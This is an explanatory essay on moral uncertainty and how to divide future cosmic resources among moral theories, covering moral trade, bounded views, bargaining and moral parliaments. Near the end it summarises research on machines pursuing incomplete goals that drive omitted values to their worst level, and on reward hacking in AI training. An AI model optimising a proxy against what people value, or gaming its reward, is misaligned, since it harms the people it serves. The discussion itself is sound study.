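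Suppose a common-sense group and a group of total utilitarians each start with half of every galaxy. The common-sense group could trade its half of the distant galaxies for the rest of the Milky Way. On the utilitarians' view, the value of the future would rise from 0.5 to almost 1. The common-sense group would have a whole galaxy for its utopia and would lose only resources of little use to it.

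Two linear groups have much less to offer each other, because each loses as much from giving up a typical galaxy as the other gains. Forethought suggests they could still trade if, for example, one group preferred nearby galaxies, wanted resources sooner, or was more willing to risk choosing a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. It also warns that superficially similar views can leave little room for a deal. If Annie and Bob both care about worship but favour different gods, each has less to gain from the other than from Claudia, who mostly cares about the environment.

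The same resources could also serve more than one theory at once, which the three allocation examples rule out. In Ord's example, Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to opposing sides of a gun control campaign, but they agree to send the $2,000 to Oxfam instead because both think it is a good charity. Similarly, people who value only bliss and people who mainly value wisdom could agree to create beings that are very blissful and very wise, which Forethought calls a "hybrid good". If a universe of such beings were worth 0.8 on both theories, its expected choiceworthiness would be 0.8, compared with 0.6 for giving everything to A. The hybrid could therefore be the better choice even if both theories were linear.

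A hybrid future might not contain much variety, though. If one kind of mind had the best combination of bliss and wisdom, people using a hybrid to hedge against being wrong about value would fill the universe with copies of that mind.

Forethought thinks hybrids are unlikely to help two linear views very much. The most efficient way to produce value according to each view is probably very specific, so something designed for both would probably fall far short by either view's standards.

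Moral trade also differs from hedging in how it distributes resources. Ord notes that both involve looking for Pareto optimal options, meaning that no other option is better on one view without being worse on another. But in a trade, nobody has to accept less than they would get without a deal. What each view gets therefore depends on what its supporters start with, and a view with no powerful supporters may get nothing, however likely it is to be true.

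Ord accepts that trade guarantees an improvement only on the views of the people who trade, but he expects it to be good on the correct view too, because he thinks people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. Forethought is less hopeful. It argues that if there are objective moral truths, the correct view would probably strike most people as very weird, and they might not want to act on it. Ord's argument seems reasonable for poverty and animal suffering, where many people already care about the things that plausibly matter. It is much weaker for questions on which few people have a settled view, such as which kinds of digital mind to create.

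There are also practical problems. Victoria has to trust that Paul has given up meat and wouldn't have done so anyway. Forethought adds that a majority could ban something that only a minority values, and that one group could try to extract concessions from another by threatening to create things the other thinks are terrible.

### Which theories are easy to satisfy?

The Milky Way division works so well because, on the common-sense view, one galaxy or even one solar system is enough for a near-best future. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that few plausible views are so easy to satisfy.

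Linear views require the use of nearly all the resources within reach, since an ideal civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve just a 20-billionth of the possible value. They probably also require a very specific use of those resources. On these views, each region adds value independently of the others, so if some arrangement of matter produces the most value per unit of resources, the best future repeats it as often as possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the arrangement could be as large as a planet that lasts for an epoch, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube.

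Linear views also favour a 0.001 per cent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, over a guaranteed common-sense utopia in one solar system, an implication many people find hard to accept. One way to avoid it is to adopt a bounded view, which puts an upper limit on how much value there can be. Returns must then diminish as the total approaches the limit, so a mixture might seem better on bounded views.

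Moorhouse and MacAskill reply that it depends on what the limit applies to. If it applies to the universe as a whole, people can probably change the total only slightly, because the universe may contain a vast number of other civilisations. A short enough stretch of a smooth curve is almost straight, so the view is almost linear over the range that people can affect.

In the square-root example, suppose the rule applies to everything of value in the universe, on both theories, and the universe already contains 10,000 times as much value as people could add. With half of their resources, people would then make 50.0006 per cent of the difference they could make with all of them, compared with 71 per cent if the universe contained nothing else of value. Even if the universe already contains only 0.8 times as much value as people could add, they should give everything to A rather than divide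 their resources.

Tarsney and Thomas (2020) prove more general results of this kind in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*. One concerns average utilitarianism, on which a population is better if its average welfare is higher. Suppose ten people have a welfare level of 1, and we can either raise them all to 2 or add a hundred people at 1.5. The averages would be 2 and about 1.45, so helping the ten is better. But if there are also five creatures at welfare level 0 whom the choice doesn't affect, the averages would be about 1.33 and 1.39, so adding the hundred is better. With a large enough background population, average utilitarians should rank their options by adding up how far each individual's welfare is above or below the background average. They then care about the number of individuals in much the same way as total utilitarians. Tarsney and Thomas prove a similar result for "variable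 value" views, on which extra lives add less and less value, up to a limit.

How large the background population must be depends on the options, and there is no general formula for the threshold on variable value views. Tarsney and Thomas argue that the real background population is much larger than the present human population, since the Earth has long supported trillions of vertebrates at a time. This helps less in a choice about 20 billion galaxies, because their inhabitants could vastly outnumber all the animals that have ever lived on Earth. At that scale, whether bounded views are almost linear depends on how much life there is elsewhere, which nobody knows. They probably are if the universe is as large as leading cosmological theories suggest.

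Bounded views imply that distant aliens could affect what we should do. Some people will find this absurd, and Forethought raises the objection in *Beyond Existential Risk*. They could instead apply the limit on value only to the difference that humanity makes. If that limit is low enough, a common-sense utopia comes close to it, and a small share of resources is enough.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find problems with these views too, which depend on how a view treats bad things. It could count good and bad separately, each up to its own limit, and then add the results. If a common-sense utopia around one star is more than halfway to the limit on good, then an equally large amount of bad is more than halfway to the limit on bad. One star system's worth of misery would then remove more than half the value of a wonderful civilisation of 20 billion galaxies. Alternatively, the view could subtract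 the bad from the good before applying the limit. A million galaxies of good things would then cancel out a million galaxies of equally bad things, and adding one common-sense utopia would turn a future no better than extinction into a mostly great one. Only this last kind of view is easy to satisfy, and Moorhouse and MacAskill don't find it very plausible.

If they are right, people should have less confidence in views that are easy to satisfy. But this barely weakens the case for setting aside a galaxy for such views, because one galaxy is such a small share of the available resources. Somebody with only 5 per cent confidence in such a view would gain 0.05 by providing for it and lose less than one part in 20 billion. *Convergence and Compromise* also recommends giving a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy.

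The argument counts much more strongly against dividing up everything else. Suppose people have 30 per cent confidence in a view that needs only 1 per cent of resources, 40 per cent in one linear view and 30 per cent in another. The best division gives 1 per cent of resources to the first view, 99 per cent to the more likely linear view and nothing to the other, for an expected value of about 0.70. The result is a small reserve, perhaps containing many cultures, in a universe otherwise devoted to a single use.

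### Are the best uses a thousand times better?

The answer also depends on how much better the best use of resources is than the alternatives. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses the word "valorium" for whatever produces the most value per unit of resources. If pleasure is all that matters, for example, valorium might be the computer that generates the most pleasure per joule of energy. The paper's "extremity of the best" hypothesis holds that valorium is far better than almost anything else people are likely to do with the same resources. More precisely, the hypothesis is true if likely future uses with positive value, excluding those within 10 per cent of the 99.9th percentile, are on average less than a thousandth as valuable as uses within 10 per cent of the very best.

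If the hypothesis is true, compromise designs are probably worth almost nothing on any linear theory. The being that is both blissful and wise might be worth 0.001 on each theory instead of 0.8. Dividing resources between groups would lose much less. If one group turned a tenth of the universe into valorium and everyone else produced things a thousandth as good, the future would still have about a tenth of its possible value.

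Suppose only one thing, valorium, has value, and there are a thousand equally likely candidates for what it is. Devoting the whole universe to one candidate gives a one in a thousand chance of a perfect future, while giving each candidate an equal share guarantees a thousandth of a perfect future. Variety therefore makes finding some valorium more likely but does not raise the expected value. On a linear view, where value is proportional to the amount of valorium, the two choices are equally good, so anyone who prefers the second must have a reason to avoid risk that expected value doesn't capture.

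Some evidence for the hypothesis comes from people who have had extraordinary experiences. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. Dostoevsky said a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy were worth ten years of life. If Dostoevsky's statement were literally true, those seconds would be tens of millions of times better than ordinary ones, but Moorhouse and MacAskill suspect both men were exaggerating.

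*The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) reports a survey that asked 97 adults to compare the most intense pleasures and pains they could remember with the second most intense. Over half said that the most intense was at least twice as intense as the next. This suggests that intensity varies widely, because if the range were narrow, a person's top two experiences would usually be close together. But Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call the support tentative, and they hypothesize only that the most intense experiences are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. This falls far short of showing that the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than typical ones.

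Studies of perception provide evidence against the hypothesis. The felt intensity of light, sound and weight grows roughly with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, so each doubling of the stimulus adds about the same amount to the sensation. Some research suggests that pleasant feelings follow the same pattern, which would make extreme pleasure hard to produce. Forethought points out that the pattern could hold within each kind of experience even if the kinds differ enormously in value. For example, holding newborn twins may be less than twice as good as holding one baby, but holding a baby may be vastly better than eating ice cream.

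People's intuitions about gambles also count against it. Suppose you could choose between ten years as good as the best moments of your life and a 0.1 per cent chance of ten years of the best experience possible for any being, with ten neutral years otherwise. The gamble would be the better choice if the best possible experience were over a thousand times better than your best moments. Forethought thinks the guarantee seems better, or that it is at least unclear which is better. But people may be unable to imagine such experiences. Human joy didn't need to evolve to be as strong as human pain, because an animal can lose everything in a few minutes but can't gain nearly as much in that time. Designed minds might not have this limitation.

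Whether the hypothesis is true depends on how people are likely to use resources, and they may well aim for something good. Even if almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless, the hypothesis doesn't follow. Almost every possible arrangement also fails to be a working car, but General Motors makes cars because it sets out to make them.

*Beyond Existential Risk* concludes that the right attitude is agnosticism. *No Easy Eutopia*, published a few months earlier, was less cautious and called a similar claim likely. The case is even less clear if something other than pleasure matters, since it is hard to say whether the deepest possible appreciation of beauty would be a thousand times better than an ordinary person's enjoyment of a sunset.

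A mixed future can be worse than one built for a single theory even for someone who is unsure whether the hypothesis is true. Suppose the being that is both blissful and wise is worth 0.8 on both theories if the hypothesis is false and 0.001 if it is true. Anyone who thinks the hypothesis has more than about a one in four chance of being true should then prefer a future built entirely for theory A.

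## Do theories of moral uncertainty recommend spreading resources?

Someone who has 60 per cent confidence in one linear theory and 40 per cent in another maximizes expected choiceworthiness by spending everything on the first. Many people would still want to spend something on the second. They would be making a mistake if maximizing expected choiceworthiness is the right rule, but philosophers disagree about whether it is.

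MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule as a default and depart from it only where no meaningful average exists. They argue by analogy with uncertainty about facts, where the standard method is to weight each possible result by its probability.

If one instead follows whichever theory one finds most likely, the choice can depend on how theories are counted. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes someone with 90 per cent confidence in utilitarianism, divided equally among ten versions of it, and 10 per cent in egoism. Each version gets only 9 per cent, so egoism is the most likely single theory, and this person would act selfishly despite being 90 per cent sure that egoism is wrong. Averaging avoids the problem because it gives the same result whether utilitarianism is counted as one theory or ten.

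Critics find the analogy with factual uncertainty weak. Lloyd points out in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* that a gambler who maximizes expected winnings over thousands of rolls of a die will almost certainly do better than one who doesn't, because good and bad luck even out. Moral errors don't even out, because a theory that is wrong about one choice is wrong about every choice of the same kind. This is a fair objection to the argument that averaging works best in the long run, but there are other arguments for averaging, since even a doctor who will only ever treat one patient has good reason to weigh the chances.

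### Putting different theories on one scale

Averaging requires an intertheoretic comparison, which puts the values assigned by different theories on one scale. In the square-root example, where both theories had equal stakes, the best division gave theory A 69 per cent of the resources. If the stakes are ten times as high on theory B as on theory A, A's share falls to 2 per cent, and if they are a hundred times as high, it falls to 0.02 per cent.

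The scale can also reverse the ranking of two options. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone who divides their confidence equally among three utilitarian views. The unbounded view sets no limit on how good or bad things can be, the capped view limits only how good they can be, and the bounded view limits both. On all three views, extinction is worth 0 and the best feasible future is worth 1. The common-sense utopia is worth 0.8 on the capped and bounded views but only 0.0001 on the unbounded view. The worst feasible future is worth −1 on the unbounded and bounded views but −10,000 on the capped view.

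A safety-focused option offers a 90 per cent chance of the common-sense utopia, with a 5 per cent chance each of the best future and extinction. An upside-focused option offers a 70 per cent chance of the best future, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 10 per cent chance of the worst future. Their average values depend on what one assumes the three views have in common. (Only the numbers within a row are comparable.)

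| What has the same value on all three views | Safety-focused | Upside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| The gap between extinction and the best future | 0.53 | −333 |
| The gap between the worst future and extinction | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| The gap between the worst future and the best | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Nothing; compare the views in pairs | 167 | 1,667 |

In the first row, the capped view's −10,000 outweighs everything else and makes the upside-focused option far worse than extinction. The last row uses two comparisons: the worst future is equally bad on the unbounded and capped views, because they treat bad things alike, and the best future is equally good on the capped and bounded views, because they treat good things alike. The best future is therefore worth 10,000 times as much on the unbounded view as on the other two, so the upside-focused option wins easily.

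Another method, variance normalization, rescales each moral view's values so that they have the same spread across possible outcomes. On Moorhouse and MacAskill's assumptions, the safety-focused option then comes out only slightly ahead of the other.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find variance normalization and the comparison in pairs more plausible than the methods in the first three rows, which make a view's weight depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe people could affect was over a billion times larger than they had thought. Anyone using the first method would then have had to give the unbounded view less than a billionth of its previous weight in choices of a fixed size. That seems absurd, and it also counts against the scale in the square-root example, because that scale too gives each theory's best future the same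 value. On the scales Moorhouse and MacAskill prefer, the best future matters more on the unbounded view than on the other two, so averaging would give less to the views that are easier to satisfy.

Under averaging, even a very unlikely moral theory can determine the whole decision if its stakes are high enough. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, describe a donor who is almost certain that the money should go to bed nets, which would save a child's life, but who has heard of a charity said to save souls from eternal damnation. Suppose the donor thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the religion behind this charity is true, and that if it is, saving a soul is worth as much as saving a trillion lives. The chance of saving a soul is then worth as much as saving a thousand lives, so averaging favors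 giving all the money to that charity.

Avoiding fanaticism also creates problems. Newberry and Ord cite Nick Beckstead's result that any way of handling factual uncertainty must either let tiny probabilities of enormous value dominate, reject huge improvements for the sake of minute differences in probability, or rank options inconsistently from one choice to the next.

### Dividing in proportion to confidence

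In Torn Up, another case from Kaczmarek and colleagues' paper, a donor can't decide between two moral theories. She should pay for deworming pills for distant children according to one, and support local soup kitchens according to the other. Kaczmarek and colleagues think she should divide her fortune in proportion to her confidence in each theory. Open Philanthropy, which was set up to give away Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna's billions, adopted a similar policy of dividing money among several "worldviews".

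Averaging hardly ever recommends dividing money in proportion to the donor's confidence in each theory. If the donor has 60 per cent confidence in the first theory and 40 per cent in the second, and on each theory a dollar does five times as much good at the favoured charity as at the other, averaging recommends giving all of the money to deworming.

The intuition in favour of dividing resources could be a bias. Lloyd notes that investors offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, while similar investors offered four stock funds and one bond fund often put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd reports that the intuition about moral theories survives reflection much better than the one about funds, though it may not for other people.

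Lloyd's property rights theory gives a rationale for the intuition. It assigns each moral theory a representative, who owns a share of the resources equal to one's confidence in the theory. The representatives can spend their shares however they like, and they can also trade. In Torn Up, neither representative has anything to offer the other, so the 60/40 division stands. This holds even if both theories are linear, in which case averaging would put everything into one use.

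Trade matters because a proportional division can be pointless. In another of Kaczmarek and colleagues' cases, a donor gives equal credence to total utilitarianism and anti-natalism, the view that it is wrong to create people. A proportional division would spend half of her money on fertility treatment and half on contraception, and the two would cancel out. Malaria nets have some value on both theories. If *f*, *c* and *m* are the shares that go to fertility, contraception and malaria, the money is worth 10*f* − 10*c* + 3*m* on the first theory and −10*f* + 10*c* + 3*m* on the second.

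Kaczmarek and colleagues settle such cases with a formula from the mathematician John Nash. It starts from the disagreement point, which is what happens if the representatives fail to agree. Here each would spend half the money on their own favourite, an outcome worth zero on both theories. The formula picks the option with the largest product of the two gains over this point. The product is 9*m*² − 100(*f* − *c*)², which is largest when all the money goes to malaria nets.

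So a rule designed to vindicate diversification can put all resources into one thing. The same could happen with the beings who are both blissful and wise. If a universe of them is worth 0.8 on each of two linear theories, and the representatives would otherwise get 0.6 and 0.4, both gain by devoting everything to these beings, and no mixture gives a larger product. Multiplying theory B's values by ten would multiply every product by ten, so the bargaining rule's ranking wouldn't change. Averaging would then favour a universe built for B, with a value of 4, over a universe of these beings, with a value of 3.68.

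Ownership can also waste resources. Suppose theory A needs only 1 per cent of the resources but its representative owns 60 per cent. Theory B's representative wants the surplus 59 per cent but has nothing to offer in return. Kaczmarek and colleagues discuss a man who gives some credence to a demanding utilitarianism, but whose main moral view allows him either to give his savings to charity or to buy his dream car. They accept either use of the main view's share. By the same reasoning, A's representative could give away the surplus or squander it, whereas averaging would spend all of it on B.

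### When stakes differ, or a compromise is better

Jackson cases, such as the doctor's choice among three drugs, are a harder test for proportional division, because the sensible option isn't the best one according to any theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a flooding mine with 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking a shaft saves the animals in it and drowns the others. Blocking neither saves some of each, and using half the bricks on each shaft kills them all. A canary matters as much as a giraffe on one theory and a quarter as much on the other.

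| | Canary equals giraffe | Canary counts a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft | 16 | 8 |
| Half-block both | 0 | 0 |

Someone equally torn between these theories who literally divided the bricks would choose the worst option on both. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the bricks aren't a divisible resource in the relevant sense, since the real choice is among four outcomes. They give each representative a lottery ticket with a 50 per cent chance of making the decision. Without a deal, the representatives can expect 15 and 7.5. They both do better by agreeing to block neither shaft, which gives them 16 and 8. (If a giraffe has the same value on both theories, averaging narrowly favours saving the canaries, by 12.5 to 12.)

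Differences in stakes are more troublesome. Suppose someone transfers all their confidence in theory B to a version of B on which everything matters a hundred times as much. It seems that this should affect each theory's share, but the shares stay the same. Lloyd replies that comparing stakes between theories makes no sense. The best example is total and average utilitarianism. If a unit of total happiness on the total view counts the same as a unit of average happiness on the average view, then raising the population from 6 billion to 24 billion while halving average happiness matters 12 billion times as much on the total view as on the average view. Raising the exchange rate between the two units only causes the opposite problem in other cases, such as adding a billion people while lowering average happiness by 0.1 per cent.

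This is good evidence that some pairs of theories have no common scale, but Lloyd's reply requires that no pair has one. MacAskill and colleagues point to two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count. Saving a human life seems to matter equally on both. Lloyd disagrees, because humans arguably matter more on the version that excludes animals, but admits having no conclusive argument.

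Trade lets an allocation reflect how much each decision matters within each theory. Suppose that somebody has 100 units to spend now and 100 later, and that far more is at stake in the first decision under one of two equally likely theories, and in the second under the other. In Lloyd's example, the theories' representatives get 750 each if they divide both budgets, and 1,100 each if one controls the first budget and the other controls the second. But people who are making a final division of all the resources they will ever have can't make this trade, because they have no later decision to trade.

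### Parliaments and other bargains

Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 that a morally uncertain person could imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to the person's confidence in it. In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates negotiate in the belief that a lottery will decide the outcome, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the vote. This belief gives a majority some reason to bargain with even a small minority. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so an option with almost no support can't win by luck.

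Whether this parliament would choose a mixture depends on how value grows with resources. If value grows with the square root of resources, theory A's 60 delegates expect a value of 0.6 from the lottery and theory B's 40 delegates expect 0.4. Any division that gives A between 36 and 84 per cent of the resources is better than the lottery for both groups, so they have good reason to agree on one. If value is linear in resources on both theories, no division is better than the lottery for both groups, and A gets everything if the delegates vote for their own favourites.

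Newberry and Ord admit that a parliament's majority preferences can form a cycle. With three equally likely theories, two-thirds of the delegates might prefer future X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, so the winner would depend on which two futures they were choosing between. Newberry and Ord call this a major theoretical defect, and it is closely connected to Beckstead's result.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, use no voting. They score each option by taking its gain over the disagreement point on each theory, raising that gain to the power of one's confidence in the theory, and multiplying the results. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome on each theory, then for two linear theories the product is *x*^0.6 × (1 − *x*)^0.4, where *x* is A's share. This is largest at *x* = 0.6. When there is a good compromise, however, the rule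 tends to select it. Suppose three options are worth 1, 0.7 and 0 on the first theory and 0, 0.7 and 1 on the second. Anyone with between 30 and 70 per cent confidence in the first theory should then choose the middle option alone.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt don't settle on one disagreement point. Another candidate is a lottery in which the winning theory decides everything. Lloyd shows that the choice of disagreement point matters when value according to theory A grows with the square root of resources and value according to theory B is proportional to them. A's representative is then averse to risk and will accept about half the resources to avoid the lottery. If the disagreement point is the worst outcome on each theory, A gets 43 per cent. If each representative starts by owning a share, A keeps 60 per cent. Lloyd sees no reason why a theory should get less because its representative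 is more averse to risk.

A more serious difficulty for anyone who wants variety is that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule can make a lottery exactly as good as dividing resources. For two linear theories, a 60/40 division is no better than a lottery with a 60 per cent chance of giving everything to theory A and a 40 per cent chance of giving everything to theory B, even though the lottery is certain to produce a future shaped by only one theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to divide their donations would be just as happy with the lottery, and they count this against the rule. Lloyd isn't sure it is a problem, but under the property rights theory, each indivisible unit of resources gets its own lottery, so 20 billion galaxies would be divided almost exactly 60/40.

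The answer can also depend on what counts as a single decision. Jenny must choose whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give a budget to homeless people or to reducing the risk of extinction. She is equally torn between a utilitarian theory, on which extinction matters much more, and a common-sense theory, on which killing does. If she takes the decisions separately, then under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's rule she should toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, she should let the two die and spend the money on reducing extinction risk, following each theory on the issue that is more important under that theory. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a decision should cover whatever plan a person can settle on now. That gives a sensible answer for Jenny, but it is less helpful for space settlement, where people may disagree about which plans they can settle on now.

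Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's draft tentatively preferred a form of averaging to bargaining. In the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), they call it an open question which of the two is better.

### Mixtures that look good on every view

A mixture can also be attractive because its parts offset each other's harms. In *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty*, St. Jules considers charities that help people in poverty, farmed animals and wild animals. Saving human lives might lead to more factory farming, and helping farmed animals might harm wild ones, so each charity may do more harm than good on some plausible view. Yet a portfolio of all three, with most of the money going to animals, could be better on every view than doing nothing.

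Suppose project P is worth 3 on theory A and −1 on theory B, and project Q is worth −1 on A and 3 on B. Funding half of each is worth 1 on both theories. The split is good on both because each project does more good on one theory than harm on the other. If the harms were 3 and the benefits 1, every mixture would be bad on at least one theory.

A commenter on the essay objected that if the values can be added on a common scale, at least one of the projects must be better than doing nothing, so the reason to hedge is unclear. St. Jules agreed about cases with a common scale, but replied that hedging is for cases without one. In the example, P is better than nothing if theory A gets more than a quarter of the total weight, and Q is better than nothing if A gets less than three-quarters. At least one is therefore always worth doing. Someone with no idea how to weight the theories can't tell which,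 but can tell that the mixture is better than nothing, because that is true whatever the weights are.

St. Jules thinks it is irrational to choose a portfolio if another is better on some plausible view and worse on none. The stronger rule, to choose only portfolios that are better than doing nothing on every view, is more of a personal preference. It gives doing nothing a special status, which is hard to justify if all that matters is how good the results are.

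### Is moral hedging a mistake?

Some philosophers reject moral hedging altogether. Ittay Nissan-Rozen's *Against Moral Hedging* (2015) offers a counterexample to maximizing expected moral value and related rules. According to MacAskill and colleagues, it argues that nobody can plausibly account for moral and factual uncertainty at the same time. The problem arises when someone is unsure how risk-averse they morally ought to be.

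A simple case shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose people have equal confidence in two theories. They could toss a coin to decide which theory's best future to build, where each future is worth 10 on its own theory and 0 on the other. Or they could build a compromise worth 4 on both. Either result of the toss averages 5 across the two theories, so tossing the coin seems better. But suppose that, on the first theory, a gamble is only as good as its worst result. The toss is then worth 0 on that theory and 5 on the other, an average of 2.5, so the compromise seems better.

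MacAskill and colleagues would give up Standard Dominance, Nissan-Rozen's name for the principle behind the first line of reasoning. They argue that someone unsure how much risk morality allows shouldn't find it plausible. This seems right, because judging the toss one result at a time ignores its risk, which is what counts against the toss under the first theory.

Elizabeth Harman and Brian Weatherson have a more basic objection. They think moral uncertainty, unlike factual uncertainty, makes no difference to what a person ought to do. If pleasure is all that matters, people ought to fill the universe with pleasure, and hedging would be wrong even if their doubts were reasonable. Harman worries that the opposite view would excuse people who do terrible things because they sincerely hold terrible moral views. Weatherson argues that good people care about things like the welfare of others,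 not about doing whatever morality turns out to require.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept that, in one sense, people should simply do what the true moral theory says. They assume that, in another sense, what people should do depends on what they have reason to believe. A hiker who packs a raincoat on a day that turns out dry didn't need it, but may still have been right to pack it. Advice to follow the true theory doesn't help people who must divide up the galaxies, because they don't know which theory is true.

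Weatherson's point about motives is also compatible with hedging. Someone can care directly about happiness, knowledge and friendship without being sure how much each matters. Harman's worry has more force, especially against proportional division. A person with 40 per cent confidence in a theory that endorses slavery would have to devote 40 per cent of their resources to what it recommends. One answer is to use the confidence a person ought to have, given the evidence and arguments, instead of their actual confidence. MacAskill and colleagues leave open which a theory of moral uncertainty should use.

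For a person with 60 per cent confidence in theory A and 40 per cent in theory B, the rules favour a mixture under the following conditions.

| Rule | When it favours a mixture |
|---|---|
| Follow the most likely theory | Only if that theory itself favours one |
| Maximize expected choiceworthiness | If returns diminish fast enough, given the scale used to compare the theories |
| Give each theory a share and allow trade | Even on linear theories, unless both sides prefer a single compromise |
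| Maximize the weighted product of gains | Even on linear theories, though a weighted coin toss is then just as good; a strong compromise can win instead |
| Hold a moral parliament | If both sides prefer some division to a lottery, as they do when returns diminish |
| Choose what is better than nothing on every view | If each part's harms on one view are smaller than another part's benefits |
| Follow the true theory, whatever one believes | Only if the true theory favours one |

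## Which moral mistakes does variety protect against?

Most of the calculations so far assume that whatever people build for one moral theory is at worst worthless according to the others. Some moral mistakes fit this assumption. If pleasure isn't the only thing that matters, a universe that only repeats blissful experiences leaves out goods such as knowledge and friendship, which is a mistake of omission. Other futures contain something terrible, such as slavery or torture on a vast scale, which is a mistake of commission. Variety makes the future more likely to contain something good, but for the same reason it can also make the future more likely to contain something terrible.

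### When one missing value spoils the rest

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, argues in *Value is Fragile* that human value has many dimensions and that losing just one of them could make the future worthless. A mind with nearly all human values but no sense of boredom, for example, might spend the rest of time replaying a single highly optimized experience. A mind that wanted the feeling of discovery, but didn't care whether it had discovered anything, would live in a permanent illusion. A mind that valued everything except conscious experience might make real discoveries with no one conscious to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky isn't sure this is possible. He thinks more than one omission would be this bad, though not every one.

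Yudkowsky hopes for a galaxy of strange beings with strange goals that is wonderful in ways humans can't foresee, but he doesn't expect one to appear by chance. He thinks the human dislike of repetition is an accident of evolution, and that most possible minds would explore only while exploring was useful and then repeat the best thing they had found.

If he is right, variety alone is a weak hedge. Suppose people picked a goal at random for each of ten regions of space, and each goal had a one in a million chance of being any good. The chance that at least one was good would be only about one in 100,000. People who hedge have to spread their resources over things that somebody has some reason to value.

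Yudkowsky's essay mostly states its conclusion and relies on his earlier writing for the argument. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a related result in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, and a machine pursues only some of them. More of any attribute is always better for the person, but the attributes compete for limited resources. If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its goal will be at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the machine could trade some of it for more of what it pursues.

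How bad this is depends on how far the neglected good can fall. Suppose total value is happiness plus freedom, and both start at 0. A machine that pursues only happiness gives up half a unit of freedom for the first unit of happiness, and each further unit takes twice as much freedom as the one before. Total value is 0.5 after one unit, −0.5 after three, and about −500 after ten. But if freedom can't fall below −2, the machine has to stop at about 2.3 units of happiness, where the total is 0.3, slightly better than at the start.

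Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if a machine's goal omits an attribute people value, and that attribute can fall far enough, the machine will eventually push total value below any given level, whatever method it uses. They assume that any large enough change to the world is either impossible or undesirable, that the machine keeps going until it can't achieve its goal any better, and that nobody changes the goal.

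These assumptions leave out goods that support each other. If people had to be free to be happy, a machine that pursued happiness would have a reason to protect freedom. The result matters most for attributes that can become very bad, because omitting one of them from the machine's goal can produce a mistake of commission. Leaving out beauty may at worst lead to a universe without beauty, but if the goal leaves out freedom from pain, the machine may fill the universe with pain.

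Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also offer two remedies. One is to keep everything the goal omits at its present level, which is hard without a complete list of what matters. The other is to let the person revise the goal often, each time including whatever would currently add the most value for the resources it takes. This works only if the machine doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than the person can respond. It also depends on openness, since a person can't revise a goal that is locked in. Neither remedy requires people to create many different ways of life.

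Later work suggests that pursuing an incomplete goal is often less damaging than this. Much of it concerns Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the damage depends on how the measure's errors are distributed. The law holds only very weakly if the errors follow a bell curve, but maximizing the measure can be harmful if huge errors are more common than a bell curve predicts. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes an intermediate case where further optimization is useless but not harmful.

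It also matters whether the errors are related to true value. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves that maximizing the measure works well if errors are unrelated to true value and rarely large. But if a measure is accurate about very good and very bad options and unreliable about middling ones, the highest scores go to overrated middling options, even though the measure is right on average. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) allows errors to depend on true value, and the cases it classifies still range from the goal reaching its maximum to the goal falling to its minimum.

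The harm from optimizing for an incomplete goal tends to come late. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high scores in AI training go along with real quality at first but later come mostly from superficial features. People who build a future around a single moral theory optimize for it as hard as they can, so they have the most to lose if it leaves something out.

### Value as a product

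Moorhouse and MacAskill have a simpler model of how one flaw could spoil a future. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, the collection that includes *No Easy Eutopia*, they treat the value of a future as the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and diversity, each scored between 0 and 1. Scores of 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. On this model, a future of happy and free clones could be far from ideal, and so could a very diverse future of happy engineered drones.

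With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is about 0.03. Only a quarter of futures score above 0.034, and one in a thousand scores above about 0.48.

Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a person who has good relationships, money and work but suffers from chronic pain. The person is one problem away from an exceptionally good life, but their wellbeing may be closer to ordinary. This seems true of severe pain, but it is less obvious that all the factors that make a future good combine in the same way. If value were the average of the five scores, a complete failure on one of them would lose at most a fifth of the possible value. The scores may not be independent either, since a society wise enough to get one factor right may be more likely to get the others right too. If the five scores always rose and fell together,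 the expected product would be one-sixth, more than five times as high as if they were independent.

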